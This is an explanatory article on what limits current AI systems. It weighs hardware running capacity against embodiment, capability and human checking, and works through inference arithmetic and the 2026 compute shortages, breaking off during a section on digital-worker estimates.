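# What limits current AI systems: the number of tasks they can run at once, the lack of a body, or something else

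## What it means to say that something limits an AI system

General-purpose AI systems are computer programs that learn patterns from large amounts of data and then perform many kinds of task, such as writing software, answering medical questions or producing images. They have improved quickly, and people disagree about what mainly limits them now. Of four common answers, the first is that the world has too little computing hardware to run enough AI at once. The second is that AI lacks a body. The third is that each system isn't skilled enough and still fails at too many tasks, however many systems run. The fourth is that people and institutions have to check, permit and use what AI produces.

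People disagree about what limits current AI systems partly because they disagree about the facts, and partly because they often have different tasks or questions in mind when they use the word "limit".

### Basic terms

Most of the systems in this dispute are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a program made of many connected nodes. Training sets the strengths of the connections, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) says that the first stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Inference means running the trained model to produce output, which happens every time somebody uses it. Training and inference draw on the same stock of hardware. The research organisation Epoch AI estimated that in 2025 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used about 44% of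 its computing hardware for inference and the rest for training and experiments.

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be as short as one character or as long as a word. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives the average as about three quarters of an English word. Many current models also write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, and those tokens take computing power too. Running capacity, the amount of inference that the available hardware can do at once, is therefore usually measured in tokens per second or in simultaneous tasks.

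The context is the text that a model can use as it writes the next token. It includes the user's request, any documents that came with it, and the output so far. The AI company Anthropic compares the context to a working memory, separate from the training data, in *Context windows*, and warns that accuracy and recall fall as the context fills up. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, a model from September 2026, can have a context of up to one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 English words. A long context takes up hardware memory because the machine must store intermediate results for it (the KV cache) while the request is active. This limits how many requests one machine can process together (the batch size).

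A copy is one running session of a model, working on its own task. All copies of a model share one set of weights, so another copy needs chips and memory but no further training. It also adds no new skill. Copies differ in their contexts and in the randomness of their output, but training leaves the same gaps in all of them. In his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, imagined millions of copies of a future model, which could work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do.

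An agent is a copy that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. A chatbot answers a query, while an agent, as Google DeepMind explained in *Conjecture Machines* (2026), starts from a goal, breaks it into steps, runs several processes in parallel and corrects errors along the way. Several agents working in parallel on one project make up an agent team. Anthropic reports in *Claude Fable 5.2* that its November 2026 model can keep up engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of other agents, even more than a thousand.

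### A test for the binding limit

Any AI system has many shortcomings at once, and a marginal test shows which one matters most. The test is to double one factor at a time, leave everything else unchanged, and see how much output rises. The binding limit is the factor whose doubling raises output most.

The idea comes from economics. Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) wrote *Growth Diagnostics* to help governments of developing countries choose which reforms to attempt first. They gave each distortion in an economy a number, λ, for the gain in welfare from reducing that distortion slightly, leaving aside its effects on the others. Where a constraint does not bind, λ is zero. They advised governments to choose reforms by the size of λ rather than simply attacking the largest distortion. For example, a country may have very high taxes on international borrowing and gain almost nothing from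 removing them, because it lacks demand for investment, not savings. Amodei applies the same reasoning to intelligence, with the example of an air force that has run out of planes and gains little from hiring more pilots.

Suppose, then, that a laboratory is looking for new catalysts. AI copies draft 100 candidate designs a day. Human specialists can check 20 a day for errors, and the laboratory can make and measure 5. Every design has to pass through all three stages, so output is the smallest of the three numbers:

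output = min(100, 20, 5) = 5 a day.

Doubling the drafting or the checking leaves output at 5, but doubling the testing raises it to 10, so testing is the binding limit. Ten times as many AI copies would produce 1,000 drafts a day, but the laboratory would still finish only 5. Economists call inputs like these complements because more of one is of little use without the others, whereas substitutes can replace one another.

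Easing the binding limit eventually makes something else the limit. With ten times its present capacity, the laboratory could measure 50 designs a day, but only 20 would reach it, so the checkers would become the limit.

Changing the task can have the same effect, even if the AI stays the same. Suppose the copies draft mathematical proofs. These need no physical test, and if the copies write them in a formal language such as Lean, a computer can check them, say 10,000 a day. Output is now the 100 proofs the copies draft each day, and doubling the number of copies doubles it to 200. Running capacity has become the binding limit, and remains so until the copies draft 10,000 a day. If they wrote the proofs in ordinary prose instead, and mathematicians could read only 20 a day, the mathematicians would be the limit.

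| Task | AI drafting per day | Checking per day | Physical testing per day | Output per day | Output with twice as many copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New catalysts | 100 | 20, by people | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Proofs in ordinary prose | 100 | 20, by people | none needed | 20 | 20 |
| Proofs in a formal language | 100 | 10,000, by computer | none needed | 100 | 200 |

The numbers are invented, but Google DeepMind describes the same pattern in real research. Its agent AlphaEvolve generates and scores candidate solutions at a scale no human team could match, but chemists still have to make a promising catalyst and measure it in the lab. Mathematics and computer science are the main exceptions, because computers can do much of the checking. Yet Thang Luong, a researcher at the company, expects that even in mathematics AI will produce breakthroughs faster than people can review them unless automated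 checking becomes standard.

The first thing the example leaves out is quality. If one tested catalyst in ten works, the laboratory finds a working one every two days. If better drafting raised that share to one in five, it would find one every day with the same equipment and staff. So the skill of the copies can matter a great deal even when their number does not. Google DeepMind reports a small real case. Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a scarring of the liver. He tested two drugs he had chosen and three suggested by the company's agent Co-Scientist on live human liver cells. Neither of his own showed any benefit, while two of the agent's three blocked the scarring. Five drugs are far too few to measure anyone's skill, but they illustrate how better candidates can produce more successes from a limited number of tests. Extra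 copies could help in the same way if a quick and reliable score picked the best 5 of 1,000 drafts for laboratory testing.

The other omission is waiting time. At a rate of 5 tests a day, each test could take an hour or a month. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, as Amodei points out. Experiments also often have to run in sequence because each builds on the last. A second laboratory would double the number of tests, but a project that needs ten month-long experiments in sequence would still take ten months.

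### Capability, volume and growth

The question "What limits AI?" can be about capability (what a system can do at all), volume (how much of that work can go on at once), or how fast either is growing. Epoch AI separates these when it considers whether AI could speed up economic growth. It asks how far AI is from fully substituting for human workers, how many AI "digital workers" the hardware can run, and how both are changing.

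Concurrency, the number of tasks that run at the same time, may well limit how much work AI does. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had enough hardware in 2025 for about 7 million digital workers, on the tasks that AI could already do. The estimate is very rough, with a 90% range from 400,000 to around 300 million, and hardware has grown since. Still, the world's working population is more than a hundred times the central figure. If everybody had tried to hand over a full day's worth of suitable tasks at once, most of them would have had to wait, and more chips would have allowed AI to do more work.

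The same claim can be false when it is about capability. Epoch AI adds that people can do many tasks that AI cannot do, however much computing power it uses for inference. On such a task, the marginal test gives zero for additional copies because none of them can finish it. Finishing it requires a change to the model, its tools or its access to the world. Bengio and colleagues, whose evidence ran to the end of 2025, listed independent work on multi-day projects among the things that most experts agreed AI could not do. Less than a year later, Anthropic described Claude Fable 5.2 as doing engineering work for days. This is a change in capability, which a count of copies would not show. Researchers try to measure such changes with a model's time horizon, the length of task (in a skilled person's working time) that it completes at a given success rate.

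Capability and volume are partly linked. A model can often solve harder problems if it gets more computing power for each one, an effect Bengio and colleagues call inference-time scaling. An operator with a fixed number of chips can therefore run many easy tasks or fewer hard ones, and a shortage of chips may in practice prevent the system from doing the hard ones at all. The claim that concurrency limits AI systems fails only for tasks they cannot do even with plenty of hardware.

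A limit that is tight today may loosen quickly, so growth needs separate treatment. OpenAI's spending on computing rose from $6 billion to $13 billion between mid-2024 and mid-2025, according to Epoch AI. This suggests that volume grew fast, but does not show how fast capability grew. More volume at one stage also does not raise output if a slower stage holds it back. If the catalyst laboratory's AI hardware doubled every year while its testing grew by 10%, output would grow by only 10% a year, from 5 a day to 5.5 and then to about 6. The slow stage may itself change over longer periods. Amodei expects other factors to heavily limit what intelligence can achieve at first, but expects AI to find ways around many of them later, for instance by developing laboratory methods that replace experiments on live animals. A statement about the binding limit should therefore specify a task and a date.

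### Two meanings of "lacks a body"

In this debate, embodiment means having a body that can sense, move and act in the physical world. A language model on a server has no such body. People who call this lack a limit may mean either of two things.

People who say that AI is limited by its lack of a body may mean that it cannot act physically. For example, it can design a catalyst but cannot mix the chemicals. This is a claim about access to the world, and a system can get some access without a body of its own. The future AI in Amodei's essay has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer and give directions to people. In a later essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei adds self-driving cars to the machines it could use and notes that people already do a good deal on behalf of others they have never met.

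People who say that AI is limited by lacking a body may instead mean that it cannot think or understand fully, because it has never had bodily experience. On this view, a system that has learned the word "heavy" from text alone, without lifting anything, is missing part of what the word means. The underlying issue is grounding, the connection between a system's symbols or internal states and the things they stand for. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* (Ma and Narayanan, 2026) describes two broad camps. One regards intelligence as information processing that does not depend on what carries it out, while the other holds that symbols get their meaning through interaction with the real world. The paper argues that intelligence needs grounding, and that a system could get it in a digital environment with consistent rules.

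Either of these claims can be true without the other. A model that has learned only from text could send commands to a robot arm, so it would have some ability to act but no bodily experience. A model that had learned to move a simulated body would have something closer to that experience but still could not lift a real cup. If AI is limited only because it cannot act, then giving it robots, or people who follow its instructions, should raise output in work like the catalyst tests but not help it prove a theorem. If bodily experience is necessary for understanding, a system without it should also fall short at some work that can be done at a desk, and better laboratory robots would not fix that.

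## How many tasks AI hardware can run at once

The number of copies a machine can run depends on what each one is doing and how fast it runs. One rack of current chips can handle roughly 12,000 short requests at once, answering each at a comfortable reading speed, but only a few hundred if each involves a very long text that the machine hasn't already processed. The operator can often run more at once by running each one more slowly.

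### How one machine serves many requests

The chips that run language models contain processors, which do the arithmetic, and fast memory beside them, which holds the weights. A processor has to load each weight from memory before using it. Either the loading or the arithmetic can limit how fast the model runs.

A request goes through two stages. The first is prefill, in which the model reads the input. The whole text is already available, so the processors can work on all its tokens in parallel. For each token they compute two sets of numbers, called keys and values, which the model uses when it processes later tokens. These numbers make up the KV cache. Without it, the processors would have to reprocess the whole text for every new token.

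The second stage is decode, in which the model writes its output one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. Each step requires reading the weights and the request's whole KV cache, but involves little arithmetic. If the machine served only one request, its processors would spend most of their time waiting for data.

Operators put many requests into a batch because all of them use the same weights, so the machine can fetch the weights once and write one token for every request. But each request also has its own KV cache, which holds the keys and values for its text, so every extra request adds another cache that the machine must store and read at every step. Only requests that begin with the same text can share part of a cache.

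Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates the time for each stage with a simple rule:

time = max(computing time, data-moving time)

The rule takes the longer of the computing time and the loading time, rather than their sum, because the two overlap. While the processors work on one layer of the network, the hardware is already loading the weights for the next. In many cases, one time is so much longer that adding the other would make little difference.

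### A worked example

Epoch AI applied this rule to Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model with 1 trillion weights, running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 linked Nvidia chips. The rack has 13.4 terabytes (TB) of fast memory and can move 576 TB a second between memory and processors. Each request has 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. B is the batch size.

At half a byte each, the weights take up 500 gigabytes (GB), and moving them once takes 0.87 milliseconds (ms). They are moved once for prefill and once for each of the 1,000 output tokens during decode, which takes about 869 ms in total regardless of how many requests share the batch. Each request also has a KV cache of about 280 megabytes (MB), and reading it 1,000 times adds roughly 0.5 ms per request.

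Kimi K2.6 uses only 32 billion of its weights for any one token. Each of those weights requires one multiplication and one addition, and relating the token to earlier ones takes additional arithmetic. All this arithmetic takes about 1 ms per request for reading the input and 0.5 ms for writing the output.

Prefill keeps the processors busy while decode mostly keeps the memory busy, so a machine that did them in turn would always leave one or the other idle. With a technique called chunked prefill, it reads the next batch's input in pieces while it writes the current batch's output. A full cycle then takes as long as the larger of the two totals:

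cycle time = max(1.5B ms, 869 ms + 0.5B ms)

The two are equal when 1.5B = 869 + 0.5B, so B = 869. A cycle then lasts about 1.3 seconds, and the rack generates 869 × 1,000 tokens in that time, or about 667,000 tokens a second. The same formula gives the figures for other batch sizes.

| Requests in the batch | Cycle time | Tokens per second, whole rack | Tokens per second, each request |
|---|---|---|---|
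| 1 | 0.87 s | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 s | 109,000 | 1,090 |
| 869 | 1.30 s | 667,000 | 767 |
| 1,738 | 2.61 s | 667,000 | 384 |
| 8,690 | 13.0 s | 667,000 | 77 |

In small batches, adding requests barely slows the others. Going from 1 request to 100 multiplies the rack's output by 95 and slows each user by about 5%. Past 869 requests, the processors are fully busy, so the rack's output stops rising and doubling the number of requests halves the speed of each.

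Another common technique is speculative decoding, in which a small draft model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in a single pass. If the predictions are right, reading the weights from memory once produces several tokens instead of one. Epoch AI estimates that this triples decoding speed at a given batch size, and raises total output by a factor of 1.6 to 2 once prefill is taken into account. It helps only while data movement is the bottleneck, because checking the predictions takes extra arithmetic.

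Real machines fall short of these figures. Epoch AI compared its model with 111 test runs of Kimi K2.5, which has the same basic design, from a public database kept by the research firm SemiAnalysis. In the best fit, the chips reached 65% of their rated arithmetic speed and 30% of their rated memory speed, and every step had a further delay of 5 ms. Without speculative decoding, that delay alone would keep any user below 200 tokens a second, so the speeds in the upper rows of the table could not be reached. The rack's total output falls less, from a little over 600,000 tokens a second in the full version of the model to about 400,000. The lower figure is an extrapolation, since the fastest Kimi tests in the database ran on much less hardware than a full rack.

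### What long contexts cost

When each request has 25,000 tokens of input instead of 8,000, the processors become the bottleneck at a batch size of about 130 instead of 869. They have to process more tokens and relate each one to more earlier tokens, so the arithmetic grows faster than the length of the text.

Epoch AI then extended its estimate to the 27,000 GB200 racks and 21,000 newer GB300 racks sold by the end of 2025, which together accounted for about 40% of the world's AI computing power. If all of them ran Kimi K2.6, they could generate 20 billion tokens a second with 8,000-token inputs, 6 billion with 25,000-token inputs, and 500 million with 128,000-token inputs. Making the inputs 16 times as long therefore reduces output to one fortieth. Epoch AI expects this capacity to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and input length.

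These totals also allow a rough estimate, which Epoch AI doesn't make, of how many copies one rack can keep writing at once. The estimate is each total divided by the 48,000 racks, then by 35 tokens a second, which Epoch AI takes as the slowest speed users will accept. Memory also limits the number of copies. A GB200 rack has 12.9 TB left after storing the weights, and Kimi K2.6's KV cache takes up about 35 kilobytes per token.

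| Input per request | Output per rack, tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens per second | Copies that fit in memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 420,000 | 12,000 | 41,000 |
| 25,000 tokens | 125,000 | 3,600 | 14,000 |
| 128,000 tokens | 10,000 | 300 | 2,900 |

In all three cases the rack reaches its speed limit well before its memory is full. The same division gives about 570 million simultaneous copies across all 48,000 racks with short inputs, but only 14 million with the longest. A larger model would reduce all these numbers, and Epoch AI guesses that OpenAI's GPT-5.5, from April 2026, is much larger than Kimi K2.6.

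A benchmark partly checks this arithmetic. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes a test that replays recorded sessions of coding agents and adds simulated agents until the hardware can no longer keep them all at a target speed. NVIDIA reports that GB300 racks ran 57.5 agents per chip at 30 tokens a second with DeepSeek V4 Pro, another large open-weight model, which is about 4,100 agents for 72 chips. The inputs averaged 27,000 tokens, so the nearest estimate in the table is 3,600 agents.

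The benchmark and Epoch AI's calculation agree partly by luck. The benchmark used a different model, and its hardware could reuse context it had already processed, which the calculation doesn't assume. The target speed is also uncertain, because Artificial Analysis gives the lowest target at launch as 20 tokens a second, not 30. Still, two quite different methods put a rack's capacity in the low thousands of agents at this context length.

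The number depends heavily on the generation of chip. Nvidia's older H200 ran only 1.4 agents per chip in the same test, although Nvidia had tuned the GB300 system, while Artificial Analysis had configured the H200 system itself. Nvidia's *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* reports early results in which the next generation delivers up to 30 times the GB300's output per megawatt on agent traffic.

### Agents reuse most of their context

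Coding agents in everyday use have much longer contexts than the ones in that benchmark. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) describes a test built from 393 sessions that SemiAnalysis staff ran with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median request had 142,000 tokens of input and 444 of output. If a rack had to process all of that input again for every request, it could serve only a few hundred agents.

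After each tool call, the model continues from the old context plus the tool's result. It rarely has to reread the whole context, because a machine that has kept the KV cache needs to process only what is new. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected about 4,300 sessions in which 43 developers used Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex. In a typical step, the model had about 119,000 tokens in the cache, read 875 new ones and wrote 214. Across all sessions, 95.7% of the input came from the cache.

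Prices reflect the saving. Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens of new input to Claude Fable 5.2 but $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache.

For such agents, the estimate of 300 copies per rack is therefore much too low. With nearly all the reading eliminated, memory capacity becomes the limit, at about 2,900 copies with 128,000 tokens each. Running that many at 35 tokens a second would be difficult. Reading a full memory of 13.4 TB takes about 78 ms at the 30% efficiency that Epoch AI found, so each agent would get only about 12 steps a second. Speculative decoding would have to produce three tokens per step, which is about what Epoch AI expects of the best current versions.

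Quilici and colleagues compared two Nvidia chips, the B200 and the B300, which has 50% more fast memory. The model's weights take up the same space on both, so the extra memory could all hold cached context, and the B300 system had room for about 43 million tokens of context compared with 22 million on the B200 system. With 384 sessions running, 91% of the B300 system's input was already in fast memory. With 196 sessions, the figure for the B200 system was 73%, and it had to fetch nearly 20% more from the server's ordinary memory, which is larger but slower.

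### Idle agents still take up memory

While an agent waits for a tool or a person, it writes nothing, but its KV cache stays in memory unless the machine removes it. *Understanding KV Residency in Production-Scale Agentic LLM Workloads* (Arya, Bari and colleagues, 2026) covers eight days of traffic at Microsoft from Deep Research, an agent that answers a question through a long series of searches and model calls. If the machines had kept every session's cache from its first call to its last, the model would have been working for only 5.6% of that time.

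At the busiest moment, 11,358 sessions were open, and Arya and colleagues estimate that the sessions' caches would have filled 502 TB, as much as 37 GB200 racks can hold. They couldn't disclose which models Microsoft uses, so they based the estimate on the layout of an older public model, Llama 2 70B, which needs about 328 kilobytes per token. The design of the model can matter as much as the amount of hardware, since with Kimi K2.6's more compact cache, the same sessions would need about 54 TB, or four racks.

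Changing the rule for clearing memory can also lower peak memory use. If the machines dropped a cache after an hour of inactivity, the peak would fall from 502 TB to 141 TB, while the share of calls that had to read their context again would rise only from 4.1% to 4.5%. With a one-minute limit, that share would reach 14.1%.

Tools caused most of the pauses in the Deep Research traffic, but 93% of the idle time came from the 7% of pauses spent waiting for a user's next message. Zhu and colleagues found that the 4% of tool calls lasting more than a minute accounted for 85% of total tool time. The benchmark behind the figure of 4,100 agents per rack leaves out such long waits, because Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* caps simulated tool delays at five seconds.

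A server can move an idle cache to ordinary memory and bring it back later instead of deleting it. In one test that Quilici and colleagues describe, reloading a 32,000-token context this way took 0.32 seconds, while recomputing it took about 2.5 seconds. *Idleness is Relative* (2026) points out that the server still has to choose whose cache to give up when the busy agents need more fast memory than it has, or the idle agents need more ordinary memory than it has.

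A cache also helps less when requests move between groups of servers. In a Deep Research session, 89% of the context came from the cache when successive calls went to the same group, but only 29% did when a call to the same model went to another group in the same region. Better routing of requests would fix this, but more memory wouldn't.

In 44% of the SemiAnalysis sessions, the main agent started at least one helper agent with its own context. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Benchmark for LLM Inference* explains that 50 sessions can therefore produce more than 50 simultaneous requests, and far fewer a moment later. An operator who plans for the average load will have too little capacity during bursts.

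### Agents also need ordinary computers

Ordinary processors, not AI chips, do much of an agent's work, such as running programs, searching databases and clicking through websites. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured ten agent applications and found that in five of them, tools and their environments took at least as much time as the model. The simulated desktop accounted for over 70% of the time for an agent that operates a desktop computer, and running experiments took 90% for one that carries out machine-learning research.

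These environments also need memory. A coding agent usually works in a sandbox, an isolated environment where its mistakes can't damage anything else. The median sandbox in the study peaked at about 0.8 GB of ordinary memory, but one reached 28 GB while it compiled and tested code. A thousand median sandboxes would need about 0.8 TB if they all peaked at once, and a few that use far more memory could add a lot to that.

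In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), by contrast, agents spent most of their time running the model in every set of tasks, and in one set the share was 96 to 98%. The two studies are compatible because they tested different work. An agent that mostly reasons about data keeps the AI chips busy, while one that runs long experiments leaves them idle. The second study also found that generating output (decode) took 91 to 98.6% of the model's time and processing input (prefill) took the rest, as expected when most of the context comes from a cache.

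Faster AI chips can leave ordinary processors as the bottleneck. In *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution* (2025), a chemistry agent used conventional software to calculate the three-dimensional shapes of molecules. For heavy molecules, this step took 85% of the running time on one system and 88% on another with a different AI chip. Both systems finished in about the same time, so more AI chips would hardly have helped this agent.

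The software that assigns requests to chips can also become a bottleneck, because it has to track where every cached context is. Quilici and colleagues found that this sometimes reduced the advantage of large racks over smaller servers. When programmers changed one such system to do its bookkeeping in batches, median output on the same chips rose by 22% with 512 sessions running.

### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

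An operator can use the same rack to run many copies slowly or fewer copies faster. The speed gained by running fewer copies depends on how many were running to begin with. In Epoch AI's idealised formula, cutting the number of simultaneous requests from 1,738 to 869 doubles the speed of each request and leaves the rack's total output unchanged. Cutting the number from 869 to 100 makes each request only 42% faster and reduces total output by 84%.

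AI companies sell customers the option of faster responses through "fast modes." According to *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* (jianyuh, 2026), these modes need no special hardware, only smaller batches. The chips cost the same per hour but produce fewer tokens, so each token costs more.

Anthropic offers a fast mode for Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times as fast for twice the price: $16 instead of $8 per million input tokens, and $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens. The company's first fast mode, introduced in February 2026 for Claude Opus 4.6, offered the same speedup for six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). Prices also depend on competition and profit margins, so this drop doesn't show that the hardware's trade-off between speed and the number of tasks it can run at once has improved threefold.

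Whether speed is worth the money depends on the work. A company that wants summaries of 10,000 separate documents by the next morning can use thousands of slow copies. But running more copies doesn't speed up a single agent that has to write 500,000 tokens, with each step building on the last. The writing takes about four hours at 35 tokens a second and about 1.6 hours at 2.5 times that speed. At Fable 5.2's prices, the faster output would cost $40 instead of $20.

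An agent that spends much of its time on tools gains less from a faster model. Chang and colleagues measured a desktop agent that spent 70% of its time on the simulated desktop. If the model took up the remaining 30%, making it 2.5 times as fast would shorten the whole task by only 18%, at twice the price per token.

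## The case that running capacity is the main limit

People who see running capacity as the main limit start from how easily a model multiplies. Producing a million lawyers takes years of training for a million people. But once one copy of a model can check a contract, a million copies can check a million contracts. On tasks that AI can already do, the hardware then sets the output:

output = copies that the hardware can run × work done by each copy

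In April 2026, the engineer and investor Ben Pouladian said that "what the world is mainly short of is tokens," in Hindustan Times' *AI Is Using So Much Energy That Computing Firepower Is Running Out*.

Demand for AI can quickly exceed the available hardware, as Lennart Heim, a researcher who cofounded Epoch AI, explained in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. If ten times as many people use AI and each uses it ten times as heavily, providers need close to 100 times as much computing power. A customer who uses AI ten times as much costs roughly ten times as much to serve, whereas a heavy user of an ordinary web service costs the provider little more than a light one.

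In 2026, AI companies turned away work that their models could do, and new hardware quickly raised the amount they accepted. We should expect both if running capacity is the main limit.

### Shortages in the spring of 2026

In late March, Anthropic began to limit the tokens that its customers could use at peak hours, from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. Some heavy users reached their five-hour limit in 20 minutes, according to Scientific American. Anthropic also had frequent outages. Its API, which connects other companies' software to its models, was available 98.95% of the time over the 90 days to April 8, according to Hindustan Times. That is about 23 hours of downtime, compared with 13 minutes at the 99.99% that software companies typically promise. David Hsu, the head of the software company Retool, thought Anthropic's Opus 4.6 was the best model for his company's agent, but he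 switched to an OpenAI model because of the outages.

OpenAI closed its video app Sora, in part to free computing power for coding and business products. Traffic through its API rose from 6 billion tokens a minute in October 2025 to 15 billion in late March 2026, a pace that would multiply it roughly sevenfold in a year. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, said the company was passing up projects because it lacked computing power.

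Microsoft's coding platform GitHub stopped accepting new subscriptions to its programming assistant on April 20, according to *The AI rush is hitting a bottleneck* (Hindustan Times). *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in June Google limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it lacked the capacity, and that Meta told its staff to save tokens.

Rental prices rose at the same time. An hour on one of Nvidia's Blackwell chips cost $2.75 in February and $4.08 in April. The H100, which Nvidia launched in 2022, cost about 30% more to rent than it had in November, because customers who couldn't get newer chips rented older ones instead.

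The closest thing to a test of what extra capacity does came in May, when Anthropic rented a whole data center from SpaceX. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* reports a gain of more than 220,000 Nvidia chips within a month. The day it announced the deal, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its coding agent, stopped reducing them at peak hours for individual subscribers, and raised its API limits. More hardware let customers do more with the same models. One customer, Jeroen Vonk, describes in *Claude Code weekly limits stay 50% higher, now through August 31* (2026) how he scheduled his heaviest work for just after his weekly limit reset.

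Suppliers couldn't respond quickly. According to Hindustan Times, the five largest builders of data centers had tripled their capital spending since 2024 to more than $750 billion a year, while about 50 makers of chips and other equipment had raised theirs by only half. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, needs two to three years to build a new factory. It also has reason to be cautious, since Heim says it would go bankrupt if it built factories that then stood partly idle. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, later raised a similar worry in Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers' inflated expectations*, warning that several chipmakers may be counting on the same orders from the same few AI companies.

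### The shortage in late 2026

By December, some of the caps had eased. Anthropic's five-hour limits were still double their old level. According to *The Raise That Is a Cut* (paddo, 2026), the company temporarily raised its weekly limits by 50% in May, and the permanent limits since September 14 are 25% above the old level but 17% below the summer level. Anthropic had warned in August that capacity might be tight.

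Other companies were still rationing. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced a daily cap in November, reduced the length of text users could enter at once, and blocked them from resuming conversations after seven days of inactivity. In its app, the company blamed a lack of computing power. On one marketplace for AI models, weekly use of its V4.1 Flash model had more than quadrupled in under three months, according to CNews' *DeepSeek не хватает мощностей* (2026). Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October that the company was working to add capacity, and that developers had used its new Gemini 4 Argon heavily despite limited capacity (The Free Press Journal's *Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search*).

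Memory chips remained scarce. The three big producers had said in the spring that they had sold most of their 2026 supply. Fakti.bg reports that by November one of them, Micron, had contracts for more than 75% of its deliveries for fiscal 2027, and its managers wouldn't say when supply would catch up with demand.

Falling chip rents are the best evidence that the shortage is easing. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarises a SemiAnalysis report from late November. SpaceX had cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12. An index of actual rental deals showed that prices for three types of Nvidia chip had fallen by 9 to 24% from their autumn peaks. Anthropic was reportedly going to give up about 50,000 older H200 chips that it rented from SpaceX. *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need*, an article in The Information,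 cites brokers who said that some AI startups had rented more servers than they could use.

Rental prices fell from a very high level. Rents for the B200, a Blackwell chip, were still 48% higher than in late August. The market price of an H200 was $6.53 an hour, well above the April price of the newer and faster Blackwell. Analysts at New Street Research, cited by CafeF in *Cơn khát GPU AI có dấu hiệu hạ nhiệt* (2026), thought that SpaceX had merely brought small customers' prices close to what Anthropic and Google already paid. Sen reports in *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* that Musk said Anthropic might want another 10 gigawatts of capacity, although Musk has an interest in saying so because his company rents out the chips.

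Sales figures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion for two months, and its quarterly results were nearly 20% below its projections (EconoTimes, *OpenAI's Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November*, 2026). A company that could sell every token it produced should bring in more revenue as it adds chips. But OpenAI had cut its prices aggressively (The Straits Times, *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, 2026), so it may have been selling more tokens for the same revenue.

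The shortage is getting worse in China. New American rules stop Chinese companies from using advanced chips in foreign data centers, which provided nearly a quarter of China's AI computing power. The head of Alibaba expects his company's shortfall to grow over the next two years, according to Hindustan Times' *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*. The same rules may make more chips available in the United States.

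### Whether demand is outgrowing supply

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing about tenfold a year, while capacity was growing 3.4-fold. At those rates, demand almost triples relative to capacity every year. Even if capacity started at ten times demand, demand would catch up in a little over two years.

Current levels are harder to compare than growth rates. Epoch AI cites an estimate that all providers together processed about 5 billion tokens a second. Most of those were probably input tokens. If there were eight input tokens for every output token, the providers would have produced about 570 million output tokens a second, far below the 20 billion that the newest Nvidia racks could produce with short inputs.

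Heavier use would change this. Meta's employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month, which Epoch AI converts to about a million output tokens per employee per day. Some Apple engineers could spend up to $300 a day on tokens, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. If every software engineer who uses AI daily used this much, they would need 200 million output tokens a second at the Meta rate and 4 billion at the Apple rate. The same racks could supply either amount with short inputs, but with the very long inputs common in agent work they would produce only about 500 million tokens a second.

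By this estimate, there was enough hardware for most uses in the same months that companies were turning customers away. This is partly because the estimate is based on every rack serving customers, whereas AI companies need much of their hardware for research and training. Many also serve models larger than Kimi K2.6.

The capacity to run agents has since grown faster than the May estimate. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, it grew 4.6-fold in the year to November 2026, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each unit of computing power could therefore do about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If demand did grow tenfold over the same period, it still more than doubled relative to supply.

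The tenfold figure is the weaker of the two. Epoch AI took it from the growth in tokens processed by Google and by all providers together, without knowing how large the models were or how much price changes had affected use. More recent growth at Google has been slower. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quotes Pichai as saying that Google's model APIs processed nearly 32 billion tokens a minute in October, more than four times as many as a year earlier. Agent capacity grew about as fast.

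However, traffic includes only the requests a company serves. If Google was short of hardware, its traffic couldn't have grown much faster than its capacity, even if customers wanted to send far more requests. Hardware rents are a better guide because they rise when buyers want more than sellers have. They rose for most of 2026 and then fell a little, which suggests supply began to catch up in the autumn.

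Agent use inside an AI company gives some idea of how much work people will hand over when agents are easy to get. Epoch AI found that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at API prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. That rate can't last long, because a year of it would be about a 4,000-fold increase.

### How many workers the hardware equals

Supporters of this view also point to estimates of how many people's work the hardware could do. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers. It divided the number of tokens OpenAI's models produce in a day by the number a day of human work would take.

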